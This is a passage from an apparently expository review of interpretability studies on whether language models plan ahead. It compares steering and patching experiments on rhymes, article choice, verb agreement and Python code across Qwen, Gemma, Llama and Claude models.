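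This is good evidence that a word represented at the newline can shape the whole line. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the published evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outside researchers can't examine.

### Forward and backward planning

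Hanna and Ameisen use these results to define what they call latent planning, meaning planning that the model doesn't write out. A model plans for a later word or concept if it has an internal representation that

1. causes the model to produce that word or concept further ahead than the next token, which they call forward planning;
2. causes the model to write earlier words that make it fit, which they call backward planning.

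They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would satisfy the first condition. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation of Austin probably plays no part in producing it, and the second condition would not be met.

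### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" provides a simple test of both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant", so it has to anticipate the noun to get the article right. Hanna and Ameisen tried 458 prompts like this on five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All five chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where "an" was correct.

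To find out how the models chose, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which approximate the output of each MLP with a small number of active features. They then calculated how strongly each feature affected the others. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features that favoured "an".

They checked this by editing the noun's features. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely when the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely when the model had been wrong, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't have this effect. None of the edits had much effect when the correct article was "a", perhaps because the models already tend to predict the more common article.

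The features for "accountant" might have favoured "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the noun's features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, so a large part of the influence must normally pass through intermediate features.

A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, with no planning involved. That explanation is less likely in a second task, where the model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to work out that the answer is 1 to choose "is". The smaller models could work out the number but often didn't use it to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog". The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters chose the right verb every time, and boosting the features for the number helped the weaker models.

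The ability varies by language. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", recall of "la" never exceeded 60%, and the models had few active features for the noun. Chinese uses different measure words for different nouns, much as English uses "loaf" for bread. In a test with ten sentences, replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word up to 52% of the time.

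Next-token training rewards this kind of lookahead immediately. If we ignore adjectives, the right probability for "an" is

P("an") = Σ P(noun)

where the sum runs over the nouns that begin with a vowel sound. Suppose an article is certain to come next, and the noun after it will be "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with probability 0.1 or "bookkeeper" with probability 0.2. A good predictor should then give "an" a probability of 0.8. To do so, it has to represent which nouns are likely, but it doesn't have to prefer one of them or choose the article in order to reach it.

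### Couplets in the same models

The tests with articles measure lookahead over only a word or two. To test a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if only the vowels had to match.

The larger models mostly seemed to retrieve the rhyme late. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active. They caused attention to carry features for the sound of "stayed" forward from the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen had selected only couplets that rhymed without intervention, and suppressing these end-of-line features reduced rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Boosting them early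 in the line made the rhyme appear more than two words earlier in the same models.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the rhyme sound shaped the next line. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted features for a different one. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given that they rhymed only about 60% of the time without the edit. The effect meets their definition of forward planning.

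The edit also changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling would have, but the new words didn't suit the new rhyme any better. The researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the edited line, then had the model complete both with the edit still in place. It produced the new rhyme equally often after either line. If the model had written the edited line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the edited line.

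They also had the models complete the edited lines without applying the edit. About 60% of these lines ended with the original rhyme, compared with nearly 100% of the original lines. This could mean that the edited lines suited the original rhyme less well. But the figure for the original lines is misleadingly high, because all of them had already ended with a successful rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found hints of planning over shorter distances. In some models, features for a word such as "night" were active just before a phrase like "in the night". When they boosted such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes adapted the words before the boosted word to fit it, for example by adding "in the" before "night" or writing "a recurring dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the earlier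 words to it.

### Why another test found backward planning

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines with ten different rhymes. To change one rhyme into another, they calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

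and added this vector at one token near the end of the first line. For example, Gemma 2 9B completed a couplet about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards rhymes like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one.

To test whether the second line led up to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word, then had the model complete what remained. One such fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". If the model had chosen the earlier words to fit that rhyme, the new last word should rhyme with the original more often than chance. It did for all 23 models. Lines written under steering also led to the rhyme they were steered toward about as often as ordinary lines led to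 theirs.

The two teams had the models complete the lines under different conditions. Hanna and Ameisen left the edit in place, so it pushed the model towards the new rhyme after both lines and may have hidden a difference between the two lines. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so only the words of the second line could favour it. Their test is therefore better at detecting a small effect.

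However, it can't show how early that effect begins. A line could pass if only its last few words anticipated the rhyme, as in "a golden light". That would fit Hanna and Ameisen's finding of planning over short phrases. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually made a large difference only towards the end of the second. In four couplets, giving these two heads their steered activity recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect at the point where the two versions of the line diverged.

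Both teams found that models were better at anticipating a sound than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "light" and "night", which rhyme, they could change a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. A model can represent that a line must rhyme with "tight" without having settled which word will end it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, seems to have represented particular words.

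The results for articles differ in a similar way. Maar and colleagues changed models' activity at the end of the question to steer them from one answer to another, such as from "an elephant" to "a whale". The choice of article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models, including small ones. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "an" became the model's top prediction. The two results are compatible because a small model may give "an" a higher probability when it anticipates "elephant" and still choose "a".

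But steering may change the article directly, without changing the planned noun. The average activity before "an elephant" could contain information about "an" as well as about the elephant. Maar and colleagues tested for this in Gemma 3 27B with questions about how many keys were left. When the right answer was 1 and they steered towards 3, the verb changed to the plural 53% of the time, but the number never changed. In these cases, steering seems to have changed the verb without changing the planned answer.

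Steering in the other direction changed the verb and the number each about 9% of the time. For one question, the steered model wrote "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. It never answered "1" when the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead. So the steering must have changed more than the verb, though the evidence comes from very few questions.

### Where the rhyme comes from

Editing the model's activity on the last word of the first line doesn't necessarily change a plan. Making its activity on "brick" resemble its activity on "pain" may have much the same effect as changing the word in the prompt, and the model might not use that word until it has to produce a rhyme. An edit at the newline is more informative because a newline has no sound, so any information about the rhyme that the model uses from there must first have been moved there by the model.

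Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They ran each model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", for example. They copied the activity at one token from the second version into the first and checked whether the next line had the second version's rhyme. One line with copied activity ended in "appear". These are the rates for some of the larger models when the researchers copied the activity at every layer:

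| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word | New rhyme after a change at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, changes at the newline produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Yet probes could decode the upcoming rhyme there in the largest Qwen and Llama models too. These models had the information at the newline but didn't rely on it, so a researcher who used only probes would have misidentified the source of the rhyme.

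In Gemma-3 27B, changes at the last word affected the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where changes at the newline began to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer of information between the two positions to five attention heads. Copying only what these heads had carried to the newline produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole residual stream at the newline at the best single layer.

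These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of first lines. The experiment shows where the model gets the rhyme from, but it doesn't test whether the rhyme shapes the second line from its beginning, because the prompts included that line's opening words, such as "and hoped that".

Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline worked well in Gemma 3 27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone can't explain which models it works in, since it works in one with 9 billion parameters and not in one with 70 billion. Nobody has yet identified which differences in the models' design or training are responsible.

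### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues apply a stricter test. The model must have a feature that favours a particular later token, and suppressing that feature early must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later token, and remove the later token from the output. If the feature affects the later token only immediately before that token appears, they count the model as improvising.

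Gemma-2 2B continued the line about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, when the model combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab it". A model can therefore write a good rhyme without settling on it beforehand.

The four sets of criteria differ enough to explain much of the disagreement over couplets:

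| Work | What the model must represent early | What must depend on it | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A later word or concept | The later word, and earlier words that make it fit | Forward planning in larger Qwen-3 models, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | A property of the later word, such as its rhyme | The later word, and earlier words that make it more likely | Both kinds in all 23 models |
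| Ma and Rui | The rhyme, at a particular position | The rhyme of the later word | Use of the newline only in Gemma-3 27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | A particular later token | The next token, one in between and the later token | Improvisation in Gemma-2 2B |

A model that represents only the sound of a rhyme can pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Nainani and colleagues'. However, Nainani and colleagues accept any change in the intermediate tokens, without checking whether the original tokens suited the later token better.

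The same small model did pass their test on some programming tasks. The researchers examined 60 short Python problems that the model could solve. Their method gave a clear answer for 24, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma, which let it add the sorting rule. A feature for the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program sorted the pairs by the wrong element.

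Some other cases are less convincing. A tetrahedral number is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, and the formula for the nth one is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues traced the "2" in this formula to a feature in the network's first layer that was active on the word "find" in the instructions. The model can hardly have worked out the formula by then. Suppressing the feature made the model abandon the formula, but it may have disrupted how the model read the task. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features respond to several unrelated things. They also excluded cases where suppression produced nonsense.

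### Plans that change during writing

An early representation of a later word may not last. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that models begin with one plan and move to another as they read more of their own output. In their account, a model infers a whole continuation s from the text I it has so far:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

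Here P(s) is how likely the continuation is in general, and P(I | s) is how well it explains the text so far. Yan and colleagues argue that human-written text leaves the model uncertain, so P(s) dominates at first. The model's own text is more familiar to it, so its plan should become more stable as it generates more.

In one experiment, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters wrote sequences of 60 random guesses at people's heights. A regression then predicted each number from the model's activity a fixed number of tokens earlier. Activity predicted nearby numbers better than distant ones, as in other studies of lookahead. But at a distance of eight tokens, the fit improved as the sequence went on, reaching an R² of nearly 0.8 in the Llama model and close to 1 in the Qwen model by the end.

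This would also happen if the sequences became repetitive, which is a real possibility because the models always chose their most likely token. A model can produce a repetitive sequence without planning it. Each regression also used only 69 sequences, with several thousand numbers describing the activity in each, so a good fit is weak evidence. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether editing the activity changed later numbers.

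In a second experiment, the models received 64 random numbers and had to produce more from the same distribution. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and its later numbers moved towards the correct average. When Llama continued a sequence of its own numbers, its first new number averaged 9.4. Qwen's first numbers were closer to the true average, and starting from its own sequence made no statistically significant difference.

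These results show that a model's early outputs can be biased and that it can correct for the bias later. But Llama could have done this by adjusting each prediction to the numbers so far, without representing a whole continuation. The equation doesn't show that Llama represented one either, because any set of next-token probabilities implies a probability for every whole continuation, even if the system that produces them never represents one.

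### What the base models add

Most of the main experiments used models that developers had trained further after pretraining. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished assistant. The Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments and both models in the height experiment had been tuned to follow instructions. Three of the teams also tested base models, which have only been pretrained.

Hanna and Ameisen found that base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters correctly produced "an" more often than the tuned versions did, but the tuned models did much better with "is". Base models could work out the number of dogs, but like the smaller tuned models, they often failed to use it when choosing the verb. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the sentences about professions resemble pretraining text, while further training puts more emphasis on arithmetic.

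In Maar and colleagues' experiments, base models rhymed less reliably than tuned ones and usually scored lower on the measures of planning, but they still showed forward and backward effects. In Nainani and colleagues' programming tasks, the base model solved all 11 problems on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. This comparison favours the tuned model because the researchers had selected problems it could solve.

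The base model also planned in some of the problems it got wrong. For the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, but wrote the right one when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature. In another problem, it planned a function that finds the largest digit, although the problem required sorting the digits.

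Next-token training can therefore produce lookahead without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, although recent pretraining text may include output from tuned assistants. Further training seems to help models use lookahead for particular tasks. Hanna and Ameisen expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning more strongly, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas teacher forcing replaces them with the correct tokens. None of these experiments isolates that effect.

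### Lookahead, goals and alternatives

Every study that edited a model found some lookahead, ranging from the next couple of words to a whole line. The models that did not show it were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Since several of these abilities grew with size, the negative results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

Some of the findings also show that earlier words depend on a later goal, if "goal" means only the word or sound that the text will reach. The clearest cases are the rabbit couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the choice of "an" in the largest Qwen-3 model. In both, editing the representation of the later word changed the text before it. The couplets in Maar and colleagues' experiments are further evidence, though only the words near the end of the line may depend on the rhyme. The Qwen-3 couplets show that the rhyme depends on an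 early representation, but not that the earlier words in the line lead up to the rhyme.

Planning in the sense used here also requires the model to compare alternatives by their outcomes. Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to meeting this requirement, because it represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before writing the line. Suppressing one word made the model use the other, so the rejected word was available as an alternative.

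But the model may have activated each word according to how well it fit the rhyme and the subject. It would then write the more strongly activated word without comparing the lines that the two words would lead to. The base model's two formulas raise the same problem. The model represented pieces of both and chose the wrong one, but nobody has shown that it represented whether either program would work.

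The Sokoban network provides better evidence of comparison, because researchers changed its plan by editing its representation of a move's result. A comparable experiment on a language model could use a couplet with two possible rhymes and an instruction not to mention animals. Researchers would look for the model's representation of whether a line ending in "rabbit" breaks that rule, and edit it without changing the representation of either word. If the model then switched between "rabbit" and "habit", and rewrote the rest of the line to match, its choice would depend on its representation of an outcome. None of these studies has done such an experiment.
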